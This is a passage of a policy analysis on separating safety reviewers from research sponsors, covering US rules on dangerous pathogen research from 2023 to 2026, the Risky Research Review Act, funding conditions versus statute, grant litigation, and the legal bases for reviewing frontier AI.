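Review inside the funding agency makes most sense when mistakes would be small and the reviewer handles many similar projects, because lapses then show up in time to correct them. Suppose a funder oversees 500 similar projects a year, each with a 1% chance of a minor accident under careful review. It should expect about five accidents a year, or about ten if standards slip and the risk doubles. With careful review, ten or more accidents would happen in only about 3% of years, so two such years in a row would be a clear warning. If the funder instead oversees a handful of experiments that could each start a pandemic, it might not discover that its standards had slipped until a pandemic began.

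Internal review becomes harder to defend once a single accident could do great harm to people outside the laboratory, or once projects differ so much that experience with one is little help in judging the next. A program may reach that point gradually, by beginning with routine work and later accepting a few unusual proposals under the same rules. Somebody should therefore check regularly whether the original reasons for internal review still apply to its riskiest projects.

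The agency also needs to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. After 1978, NIH published proposed rule changes before adopting them and explained its major decisions, so critics could argue with its reasoning. Critics of the P3CO reviews had only a short record of outcomes.

An outside auditor should be able to see everything that stays secret, including proposals that staff decided not to refer, and must not depend on the funder for its budget. It also helps if someone above the agency can force a change, as Califano did in 1978. An audit offers little protection if the agency leaves its findings unresolved for years, neither accepting nor disputing them.

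Some signs of trouble with in-house review appear before any audit. Senior officials may publicly praise a project or promise a launch date while its safety review is still under way. Staff may keep granting exceptions to the same program, or let safety reports go overdue without asking why. The clearest sign is that the funder has never refused or substantially changed a project its leaders badly wanted, even though independent experts reading the same proposals would have done so.

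## Judging the US pathogen research reforms of 2023 to 2026

The US government has changed its rules for dangerous pathogen research several times since critics attacked the P3CO framework. An advisory board recommended changes in 2023, the White House issued a new policy in 2024, a presidential order suspended the research in 2025, and the current policy followed in July 2026. To judge whether each step reduced the sponsor's conflict of interest, it helps to ask who refers proposals for review, who reviews them, who makes the final decision and who can check proposals that nobody referred.

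### The 2023 recommendations and the 2024 policy

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity approved its final recommendations in January 2023. It wanted the rules to cover enhanced pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent, which the P3CO framework could miss. The board also wanted researchers and their universities to help identify proposals that needed review, instead of leaving the job to the funder's staff.

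These changes would have sent more proposals to review, but the reviewers would still have worked for the sponsor's department, and the sponsor would still have made the final decision. Marc Lipsitch said that an earlier draft "makes some important advances and leaves a lot of things unaddressed" (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2022).

The White House policy of May 2024 followed much of this advice. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that it replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review, though the policy was narrower than a 2023 proposal.

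Researchers and their universities would assess a proposal first, and the funding agency would check their assessment. For the most dangerous work, a panel from the funder's department would then advise the agency, which would decide.

Two checks are better than one if they are independent. If universities flagged 60% of dangerous proposals and agency staff caught half of the rest, 80% would reach the reviewers. But a university wants the grant and the agency may want the research, so both may overlook the same proposals. If staff always trusted universities that said no review was needed, the figure would stay at 60%.

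Tom Inglesby, who had joined Lipsitch in 2020 in arguing for reviewers from outside HHS, nevertheless called the policy "a big and important step forward." The policy did not create the independent agency that some researchers had wanted to decide on risky experiments. Other researchers had feared that strict rules would stifle useful work without making anyone safer.

### The suspension of May 2025

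The 2024 policy never took full effect. It was due to start on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The deadline was September 2, 2025, and the replacement came more than ten months late.

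The order also suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. On May 7, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that in June NIH told researchers it would end existing funding too, and gave them until the end of the month to say whether their grants complied.

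Somebody has to decide which projects a suspension covers, even though it does not require anyone to weigh a project's benefits against its risks. Researchers reported on their own work, and NIH acted on guidance from the White House. NIH therefore still had a large part in deciding whether the rule applied to research it funded, as it had in the EcoHealth case.

This time critics worried that the restriction would cover too much. Several experts told *Science* that the order's wording was vague and could stop research with high potential benefits and little risk, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) put the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a rule that people mainly associate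 with pandemics. An agency that wants to show it is enforcing a ban has little reason to let a borderline project continue.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. government policy of July 20, 2026 prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one:

1. making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
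2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. helping it resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated pathogen

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences." The policy's examples include trade losses that hurt agriculture and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

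This second condition matters because the seven outcomes include some routine science. For example, researchers often adapt human viruses to infect mice, a change in the species a virus infects, so that they can test vaccines. Whether the ban covers a mouse experiment depends on how much harm the adapted virus could do to society.

The policy begins by saying that some research should not happen "in any circumstance," but a footnote tells readers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines, drugs and similar products against its possible harm. A sponsor that badly wants a project could cite this footnote to argue that the ban does not apply to it.

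Agencies may still fund borderline research, which the policy calls "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, if a new review body has reviewed it first. Research is borderline if experts would consider its likelihood of producing one of the seven outcomes "non-trivial" and it could also cause serious harm to society. The policy sets no threshold between a non-trivial likelihood and a substantial risk. Suppose an experiment has a 30% chance of making a virus more transmissible. An official who thinks "substantial" starts at 10% would refuse to fund it, while one who thinks it starts at 50% would send it for review.

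The policy also seems to contradict itself. Its main table allows borderline research after review, but under its definitions, the safety plan researchers must submit is not a plan for allowing such research.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Huxiu quoted harsher criticism from Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

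### How a proposal reaches the new review body

Before applying for federal money, a researcher must state in writing whether the proposal meets the definition of banned or borderline research. If she thinks it might, she and a committee at her university must also analyze its risks and benefits. A university official certifies that the application is truthful. The funding agency then checks the researcher's statement and looks for dangerous work that she and her university missed. If the agency is considering funding a borderline proposal, it sends a fuller assessment to the government-wide independent third-party review body (ITPRB).

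Most referrals still come from researchers and funders. But each year the review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers state that their proposals are neither banned nor borderline. This power is the policy's most important improvement on the P3CO framework, under which the HHS reviewers never learned about proposals that staff had not referred.

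In the earlier invented example, NIAID staff referred 12 of 40 dangerous proposals. If researchers had wrongly described the other 28 as safe, a 25% audit would pick up about 7, so the reviewers would see about 19 dangerous proposals instead of 12. A random sample would also let them estimate how many dangerous proposals researchers and agencies were missing.

The size of the audit matters, though, and the policy sets only a maximum. Suppose agencies receive 20,000 negative attestations a year. A 25% audit would mean checking 5,000 of them, which would take a large staff. If the review body checked only 200, or 1%, it would have about a 75% chance of missing all 28 dangerous proposals.

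The limit also means that reviewers who found many mistakes in the first 25% could not audit more that year. They might do better to check most proposals involving bird flu or coronaviruses and only a few involving harmless bacteria, but the policy mentions only random audits. It also does not require audits to take place before researchers get the money.

### How independent the review body is

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the policy would bring "independent, top-down assessments" of research that might make pathogens more harmful. But the agencies that fund the research set up the review body. Its members will include government officials and outside experts, and no rule prevents an NIH official from judging a project that NIH wants to fund. Members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't say whether working for the sponsor counts as one.

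The policy therefore doesn't guarantee structural separation. It is also silent about the review body's budget and how long members serve.

Even so, one review body for the whole government is probably better than a panel inside each department. An agriculture official or a law enforcement expert has less reason than an HHS official to protect an NIH project. But officials might review each other's projects leniently because they expect the same treatment in return. The review body writes its own charter and could use it to reduce this risk by giving outside experts a majority and barring officials from decisions on their own department's projects.

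Before accepting that the government needs another committee, a critic quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) wanted to know "what specific gap it fills, and who chooses who sits at the table." The main gap is the lack of reviewers from outside the sponsor's department, and a committee made up mostly of officials from the funding agencies would fill only part of it.

The review body must provide its members' names, but the policy doesn't say to whom. If only the White House receives them, outsiders will know as little about the reviewers as they did about the P3CO group.

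The review body makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides. If the reviewers conclude that a project is banned research, the agency should have to refuse it, because the ban applies to every agency. But the policy doesn't specify whose interpretation applies if the agency disagrees. On other questions, such as whether a laboratory needs extra precautions, the reviewers can only advise.

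The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. The policy doesn't require agencies to publish what they did in response, so the public may not learn how often they ignored the advice. The White House will know more, because agencies must send it annual reports on the projects reviewed, and its science and budget offices can audit how agencies handled researchers' attestations. The White House must also approve each agency's plan for carrying out the policy. This oversight is a check on the agencies, though the White House has its own stake in the ban it ordered.

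Once a project begins, the university committee must check at least once a year that the researchers are following the agreed safety plan. If a researcher finds that her work may have become banned research, she must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule is much clearer than EcoHealth's duty to report unexpected virus growth. But it still relies on the researcher to notice the problem, and the policy doesn't automatically send the project back to the review body.

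### The expedited route

The review body is supposed to finish most reviews within 90 days, but only "to the extent practicable." An agency head can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. To qualify, a project must be necessary to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or be "critical to national security." The agency head must first consult the director of the White House science office and the president's national security adviser.

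The agency sponsoring a project can request a fast review only if the project's potential benefits exceed its potential risks. It therefore has to judge whether they do, which is the hardest question, before the reviewers begin. The reviewers can still disagree, but some of them are officials themselves, and they would be contradicting an agency head who has already discussed the project with two senior White House officials.

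The national security ground is particularly open to a conflict of interest, because the agency that declares a project critical may also want to run it. The policy does not define "critical." However, it does not exempt urgent projects from the ban, and agencies must still wait for a recommendation before funding a borderline one.

A simple safeguard would be to let the review body decide whether a project is urgent enough for the expedited route. The body could also publish how many requests each agency makes, so that outsiders could see whether any agency was using the route for ordinary research.

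### Whether the new system is working yet

The agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body. It is unclear whether they met this deadline or who the members are.

The policy requires funding agencies to issue guidance to universities within 120 days, by November 17, 2026, and department heads to issue guidance for their own agencies within 180 days, by January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries as late as November 16, still advised institutions to watch for guidance on the policy.

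The research that NIH paused in 2025 remains on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the suspension will end only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. An agency that wants its projects to restart therefore has a reason to hurry, but one that is happy with the pause can prolong it by doing nothing. The policy sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

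The delay affects harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Some of the paused projects may not meet either definition, but their researchers must wait for the new system before they can find out.

### How the Risky Research Review Act would change the review

Congress has considered a more independent arrangement. In March 2025 Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced S. 854, which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Members of the House introduced a similar bill the same month, according to GAO. A Senate committee sent S. 854 to the full Senate without changes on September 17, 2025. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

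The table compares the 2026 policy with the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025).

| Question | 2026 policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the reviewer? | The agencies that fund the research | Congress, as an independent agency whose members the president appoints |
| Who are the members? | Officials and outside experts, with no set number | Nine people: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert |
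| Can government employees serve? | Yes | Not if they have worked for the federal government in the previous three years |
| How does it limit ties to sponsors? | Members confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. | At most four members may be current or former employees or subcontractors of five named agencies, including NIAID and the Defense Department. |
| What does the reviewer see? | Borderline proposals that agencies send, and an audit of up to 25% of negative attestations | At least 30 days' notice of every planned life sciences award |
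| Who decides? | The funding agency, after a recommendation | The board, whose decision binds the agency |
| How long does a review take? | 90 days where practicable | Up to 120 days |
| What happens in an emergency? | The reviewer should respond within 30 days. | The agency may fund the work temporarily if the board does not decide within 15 days. |
| Who can check the reviewer? | No outside auditor named | GAO, which must audit the board periodically |

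The bill would do much more to remove the sponsor's conflict of interest. The board could review any planned life sciences award, even one that the researcher and the agency both considered harmless, and would decide whether a project counted as high-risk. An agency that disagreed could ask for a meeting but could not overrule the board.

The main practical problem is the number of awards. The board could hire up to 25 staff besides its director. If agencies planned 20,000 life sciences awards a year, each would have to check 800, or more than three every working day, even if they did nothing else. The board would probably have to concentrate on certain pathogens and rely on researchers' statements for the rest. The bill would authorize $30 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

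The limit on members with ties to sponsors also has gaps. Four such members cannot outvote the other five, but they would be a majority if conflicts or vacancies removed two of those five. NIAID is the only part of HHS on the list, so former employees of CDC or other parts of NIH would not count toward the limit. The limit also doesn't clearly cover university scientists who depend on NIAID grants, though another rule would require the Office of Government Ethics to examine some of them, since it applies to any member who had taken part in high-risk research.

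The bill would let the board use the agencies' knowledge without giving them a vote. Each agency would assign at least one employee to provide technical help, but that employee could not influence the board's decision on research the agency funds. That rule may be hard to follow. An NIAID virologist who explains why an experiment is safe is giving technical help and also making the case for approval.

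The bill is weaker than the 2026 policy in an emergency. An agency head would have to tell Congress why a project was urgent, but could begin funding it if the board had not decided after 15 days. If the board later rejected the project, the researchers might already have made the dangerous virus. The bill could avoid this by allowing only preparatory work until the board decides.

The rule on public reports also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The first annual report would be due 360 days after the board set up a panel of scientific advisers, but the board doesn't have to set one up. If it never did, it might never have to publish a report, although it would still have to brief Congress every quarter.

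Independence would not necessarily make the board stricter. The bill lists 11 factors for the board to consider, including whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether a safer method could bring the same benefits. No single factor is decisive, so the board could approve an experiment that the 2026 policy bans.

### One bird flu proposal under three sets of rules

Suppose a university laboratory asks NIAID for money to study an H5N1 virus found in dairy cows. The researchers want to add mutations one at a time to see which ones let the virus spread through the air between ferrets.

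Under the P3CO framework, NIAID staff would almost certainly refer this proposal to the HHS review group, because its purpose is to make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible. The group would weigh the risks and benefits and might well recommend approval with changes, as it did for the two bird flu projects in 2018. NIAID would then decide whether to fund it.

Under the 2026 policy, NIAID should refuse the proposal without sending it for review, because the researchers are trying to make the virus more transmissible and the result could clearly cause great harm. NIAID could avoid refusing it only by misclassifying the research or arguing that the benefits exempted it from the ban.

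Under the Risky Research Review Act, the board would have to review the proposal because H5N1 is a type of influenza A, which is on the bill's list of dangerous pathogens. The board could reject the experiment, or approve it and set minimum safety requirements for the laboratory. NIAID could not fund the project without the board's approval.

The differences are larger when the danger is less obvious. Suppose the researchers instead want to grow the same virus in human airway cells to learn how it causes disease. They aren't trying to make it more transmissible, but there is a 20% chance that a more transmissible version will emerge. They tell NIAID that the proposal needs no special review, and NIAID's staff agree.

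| Rules | What happens next | Who could still stop the project before funding? |
|---|---|---|
| P3CO framework | The proposal goes to an ordinary funding decision. | NIAID |
| 2026 policy | The review body has at most a one-in-four chance of auditing the proposal, possibly after the award. | NIAID, perhaps after an audit |
| Risky Research Review Act | NIAID must notify the board at least 30 days before the award. | NIAID or the board |

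If the 2026 review body did audit the proposal, it might decide that a 20% chance was only "non-trivial" and recommend funding with extra precautions, or it might call the risk "substantial," which would put the project under the ban. The bill has a lower threshold, covering any experiment that "may enhance" a listed pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, so a 20% chance should be enough to require the board's approval. But the board would have to notice the proposal among thousands of others.

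In some cases, though, the 2026 policy is stricter than the bill. Suppose the laboratory grows a seasonal flu virus repeatedly until it can escape people's existing immunity. The bill excludes seasonal flu unless researchers have added genetic material from a pathogen on its list. This virus would have changed through its own mutations, so the experiment would seem to avoid mandatory review even if the new strain could spread around the world. The 2026 policy has no exclusion for seasonal flu, and weakening people's immunity is one of its seven outcomes. NIAID would have to refuse the project if it thought the new strain could do serious harm to society.

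## Choosing between funding conditions and statute as the legal basis

Whoever designs a safety review has to choose its legal basis. A funding condition binds only researchers who accept government money, while a statute can also bind those who don't. The 2026 policy and the Risky Research Review Act both control research by controlling federal awards, so a drug company that takes no federal money would not need permission under either to run the seasonal flu experiment.

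### How a funding condition binds researchers

A university that accepts a federal grant also accepts its terms. Under the 2026 policy, agencies have until January 16, 2027 to add three enforcement terms to every life sciences award:

- The recipient confirms that complying with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The agency may treat a researcher's violation as her employer's.
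- The agency may cut off current funding at once and make the researcher or institution ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

The word "material" comes from the False Claims Act, which Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls the government's main civil tool against fraud. A recipient can break this law by certifying that it has met a condition of payment while knowingly hiding a violation that would matter to the government's decision to pay. The government can then recover three times its loss.

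Suppose a researcher knows that her experiment will probably make a virus more transmissible, but she certifies that it needs no special review and wins a $2 million grant. If a court counted the whole grant as the government's loss, her university could owe three times that, or $6 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a laboratory technician could bring the case even if NIH showed no interest. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that whistleblowers can't use the False Claims Act to sue states, which protects many public universities from these suits.

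The act punishes dishonesty about an experiment's danger, however dangerous the experiment proves to be. A researcher who lies may owe millions even if the experiment turns out to be harmless, whereas one who creates a pandemic virus after honestly misjudging the experiment has not made a knowingly false claim. Even so, the threat should make universities check their researchers' statements. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, Baer (2026) advised them to document the scientific basis for each classification.

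### Why funding conditions leave the sponsor in charge

A government that relies on funding conditions can stop research only by withholding money, so the funding agency holds that power. A reviewer outside the agency can only ask it to withhold the money, unless the president or Congress orders the agency to follow the reviewer's decision. The funding agency therefore keeps the final decision under the 2026 policy, as CITI Program pointed out.

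If NIAID cancels a grant to enforce its conditions, it also loses research that it wanted. The size of the penalty depends on how much federal money the recipient gets, regardless of how dangerous its conduct was. A university with $400 million a year in federal life sciences funding could lose $2 billion over five years of ineligibility, while a company with $1 million a year could lose $5 million for the same violation. An agency might hesitate to penalize the university that heavily for anything short of a disaster, and the company might not worry much about losing $5 million.

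The False Claims Act takes some of this power away from the sponsor, because the Justice Department or a whistleblower can bring a case. But a lenient sponsor can weaken that case. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about a violation, this is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. A grantee that ignored a safety condition could defend itself by showing that NIH knew and kept paying.

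Funding conditions also bind only those who take the money. In the first footnote of the 2026 policy, the U.S. government conceded that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities. Laboratories without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. They are warned that not doing so may hurt their chances of getting federal money later, but a company that never plans to apply can ignore this.

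Universities that do take federal life sciences money must look for dangerous privately funded projects on their campuses and report them to their main funding agency every year. Baer considered this one of the policy's most consequential features. The requirement gives the government information it lacked, but the policy does not ban the private projects.

President Trump's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority. Earlier policies had not covered such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed on November 1, 2025. The following July, the policy's footnote said only that an interagency group would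 explore what to do.

### What existing statutes cover

Congress has already passed a law that covers private laboratories, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which is the basis for the Select Agent rules. With a few exceptions, anyone in the United States who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin must register, regardless of who funds the work. Some experiments need advance approval, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. If the program suspends a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must stop the work even if its sponsor wants to continue.

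These rules mainly govern who may hold a pathogen and how they must keep it. Inspectors do not decide whether an experiment's benefits justify its risks. The list also omits seasonal flu and the ordinary virus that causes COVID-19. A statutory basis does not make a regulator independent either, since the program sits inside two departments that have their own laboratories.

A second statute, 42 U.S.C. 6627, does much less. In December 2022 Congress told the White House science office to review the government's policies on federally funded research with enhanced pandemic pathogens, and to update them at least every four years. Congress also barred HHS from funding certain pathogen research by foreign entities in countries of concern. The 2026 policy cites this law as part of its legal basis. But the law gives the science office no power over private laboratories, and it doesn't say who should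 review proposals, which leaves the executive branch to deal with the sponsor's conflict of interest.

The reach of a review therefore depends on how the statute is written. The Risky Research Review Act would leave out privately funded laboratories. Florida's 2023 ban is broader and covers research anywhere in the state that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

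### How the two legal bases compare

| | Funding condition: the 2026 policy | Statute: the Select Agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Federally funded research, plus reports on private projects at funded institutions | Almost anyone in the country who holds a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Speed of change | The White House or an agency can change the terms for new awards within weeks. | Agencies can revise the list and the rules, but only Congress can expand their powers. |
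| Durability | Any president can replace it. | It lasts until Congress changes it. |
| Public comment | The law generally doesn't require it for grant terms. | Agencies normally have to invite comments before changing the rules. |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and damages for false claims | Loss of registration, fines, and up to five years in prison for possessing a listed pathogen without registering |
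| Judicial review | Recipients can sue, but they may have to go to two different courts. | Laboratories can appeal a decision and then challenge it in federal court. |

Speed is the best argument for funding conditions. In April 2025, NIH added a term about diversity programs to all its awards and withdrew it in June, about seven weeks later, according to FASEB. An agency could add a safety term just as quickly if it learned of a new danger, though it could also drop one that quickly if a sponsor complained.

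Regulators with statutory authority can also act quickly. In November 2021, CDC added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the Select Agent list. It made the rule effective on the day of publication and took comments afterward. Congress had already left the choice of pathogens to the agencies. A statute that delegates this choice gives up little speed unless a new danger falls outside its scope.

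Funding conditions are less durable than statute. The US government has replaced or suspended its rules for enhanced pathogens three times since 2024, while the Select Agent statute has lasted since 2002. Some members of Congress want to make the 2025 executive order as durable as a statute. The *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025*, a House bill introduced in June 2025, would declare that the order has "the force and effect of law."

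Turning the order into law would make it harder to revoke but would do little about private research. The order's bans and penalties apply to federal funding, and it calls only for a strategy on other research. The bill would also write into law the order's clause that nobody can sue the government to enforce it, so an outsider would have no right under the order to take NIAID to court for funding a forbidden project. In the Calvert Cliffs case, by contrast, environmentalists used a statute to make the Atomic Energy Commission change its licensing rules.

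Federal law exempts grants from the usual requirement to seek public comment before making a rule. HHS waived this exemption in 1971 and took it back in March 2025. NIH still asked for comments on its draft biosafety policy in 2026, but a funder in a hurry can skip this step. Public comment matters more when the agency making the rules also sponsors the research, because the comment period may be the only chance for people outside the field to object before the terms take effect.

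### Limits that courts place on funding conditions

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may attach conditions to federal money if they are clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, do not require anything unconstitutional and do not amount to compulsion. A ban on dangerous experiments within a funded project should easily meet these conditions if researchers can tell which experiments it covers. In a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Court added that the government may not use grants to control what recipients say outside the funded program. A safety term that restricted publication of a university's privately funded work would therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a ban on experiments within the funded project.

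Besides these limits on what a condition may require, courts have recently paid more attention to who may impose it. In the Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner* (2026), 31 local governments challenged new terms on housing and transportation grants they had already won. Two of the three judges held that the power to set conditions belongs to Congress, so an agency needs a statute that authorizes each condition. The terms they blocked included a statement that compliance with antidiscrimination law is material under the False Claims Act.

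The 2026 pathogen policy contains a very similar statement about its own requirements. The judges reasoned that Congress had defined "material" as an objective test that courts must apply to the facts of each case, and that agencies cannot replace this test by making recipients agree in advance. This reasoning does not depend on the subject of the grant. The dissenting judge would have blocked only the part of the antidiscrimination certification that covered programs without federal money.

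The ruling was preliminary and binds only courts in the western states, and no court seems to have applied it to pathogen research. Even if courts reject the materiality statement, the government could still prove materiality in the ordinary way. It would have a strong argument, because few facts could matter more to a funding decision than a federal policy that forbids funding the project. The policy's requirements about privately funded research may be more vulnerable to challenge. The Ninth Circuit rejected the antidiscrimination term to the extent that it covered programs without federal money, because the underlying civil rights law covered only federally funded programs. A university could likewise ask which statute lets NIH demand reports on research that a charity pays for.

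Conditions on future grants are also safer than changes to existing ones. The Ninth Circuit objected to agencies adding burdens long after they had awarded the money. When NIH suspended gain-of-function projects in June 2025, it promised to act within each grant's existing terms. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH's new awards since October 2025 have included a term that lets it end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities, to the extent the law allows. Another term exempts recipients from any condition that a court has blocked for them, so two universities with the same kind of grant may have to follow different rules.

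### What the grant-termination cases decided

Since early 2025, the Trump administration has canceled or frozen thousands of grants, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. The resulting lawsuits show what happens when a funder stops paying. According to Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation*, the Supreme Court indicated in *Department of Education v. California* in April 2025 that some of these disputes probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

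In an August 2025 case about NIH grants, Justice Amy Coney Barrett's deciding opinion let ordinary federal courts hear challenges to an agency's guidance but sent challenges to the resulting terminations to the claims court. The National Law Review noted that the other eight justices disagreed with this division. A researcher whose project NIH stopped under an unlawful safety rule might therefore have to defeat the rule in one court and seek the money in another.

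Winning in court may not restart the research either. In March 2026, the First Circuit found the government's 2025 funding pause arbitrary but ruled that the lower court could not order payment, according to Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). In August, another appeals court blocked a mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants but did not force agencies to pay, as Guillén reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026).

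Researchers have done better in court when they argued that an agency punished them for their views. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal over canceled grants at the University of California, leaving in place a ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026) reported that the lower courts had ordered agencies to restore roughly $1 billion. Declining an appeal does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling. Judges may also see a ban on a dangerous experiment differently, because it targets researchers' conduct rather than their beliefs.

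Under these cases, a funder can stop a dangerous project quickly, with little fear that a judge will order it to resume payments. But it can stop a safe project almost as easily, for example because the results embarrass the agency. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed giving agencies a broad power to end grants for convenience, as they can with contracts (Faegre Drinker, *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations*, 2026). Agencies could also order a temporary halt to work. In November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 70 other groups were still asking Congress to block the rule (AIBS, 2026). The rule would give every sponsor more power to stop research, but it would not require a reluctant sponsor to use that power.

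### Legal bases for reviewing frontier AI

Funding conditions are a much weaker tool for frontier AI, because its developers are funded mainly by private money. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year and has a $200 million federal contract. It would risk less than 1% of its revenue by refusing a safety condition, whereas a university laboratory that depends on NIH could lose nearly all its funding.

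Conditions can still cover what the government buys or provides. An agency can require test results before it buys a model, or reserve the right to stop using one. It can also attach terms to the use of public computers. The Genesis Mission, a federal program launched in November 2025, is meant to combine government datasets and supercomputers for AI-driven science, according to Crossan's *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*. The government could make safety review a condition of training a model on those supercomputers, but a developer with its own data centers could avoid the condition by training there.

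Voluntary agreements depend even more on the developer's goodwill. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing institute access to major new models before and after release. Such testing can find dangers that a company missed, and companies may cooperate to protect their reputations. But the agreements gave the institute no power to delay a release, and the companies that most need outside testing may be the least willing to sign.

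A president can sometimes extend a rule's reach by relying on an old statute, but that does not make the rule last. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to order AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. The order applied to private companies, but it required them only to provide information, not to get permission. President Trump was able to revoke it on his first day in office in January 2025 because the duty to report came from the order and not from Congress.

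No US federal statute requires a private developer to get a frontier model reviewed for safety before training or releasing it. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, New York passed a similar law, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state law requires a safety review, so the developer still decides whether its model is safe enough.

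The federal government has used funding conditions to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome, and to look for other grants that could carry similar conditions. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, officials will have to show that Congress authorized each of these conditions.

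The European Union's AI Act is a clear example of statutory power over private developers. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based and whoever funds them. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

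Even this law does not require a license to train a model. It generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has clearer authority over a model on sale than over one a company is still developing or uses only internally. It also excludes models used solely for military or national security purposes, whose sponsor may be the government itself.

A legislature that wanted binding review of private training would have to write that power into law. It could borrow from the Select Agent rules by requiring developers to register training runs above a certain size and letting a regulator suspend those runs. It would also have to choose the regulator. The European Commission enforces the AI Act through an office that also promotes European AI, so even a strong statute can give the power to stop a project to an agency that wants the project to succeed.

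## Choosing how far to separate the reviewer from the sponsor

A legislature that creates a power to stop dangerous research must also decide how separate that power should be from the sponsor. A separate reviewer can take over up to five of the sponsor's tasks: referring projects for review, choosing the reviewers, assessing the danger, deciding whether to approve the work, and monitoring it. The table lists the options from least to most separation.

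| Arrangement | What it can take from the sponsor | What the sponsor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal and outside reviewers | Some or all of the assessment | Referral, choice of reviewers, approval, monitoring |
| Safety office inside the sponsor, with its own budget and reporting line | Nothing from the sponsor as a whole, but assessment, monitoring and sometimes approval from its project managers | The last word, because the sponsor's head can overrule the office |
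| One body serving several funders | Assessment, and the choice of reviewers if the body picks its own | Usually referral, approval and monitoring |
| Outside board whose public recommendations the sponsor must answer | Choice of reviewers, assessment, some monitoring, and the choice of what to examine | Approval |
| Independent agency with binding power | Approval, monitoring and everything before them, if it sees every proposal | Whether to propose and pay for the project |

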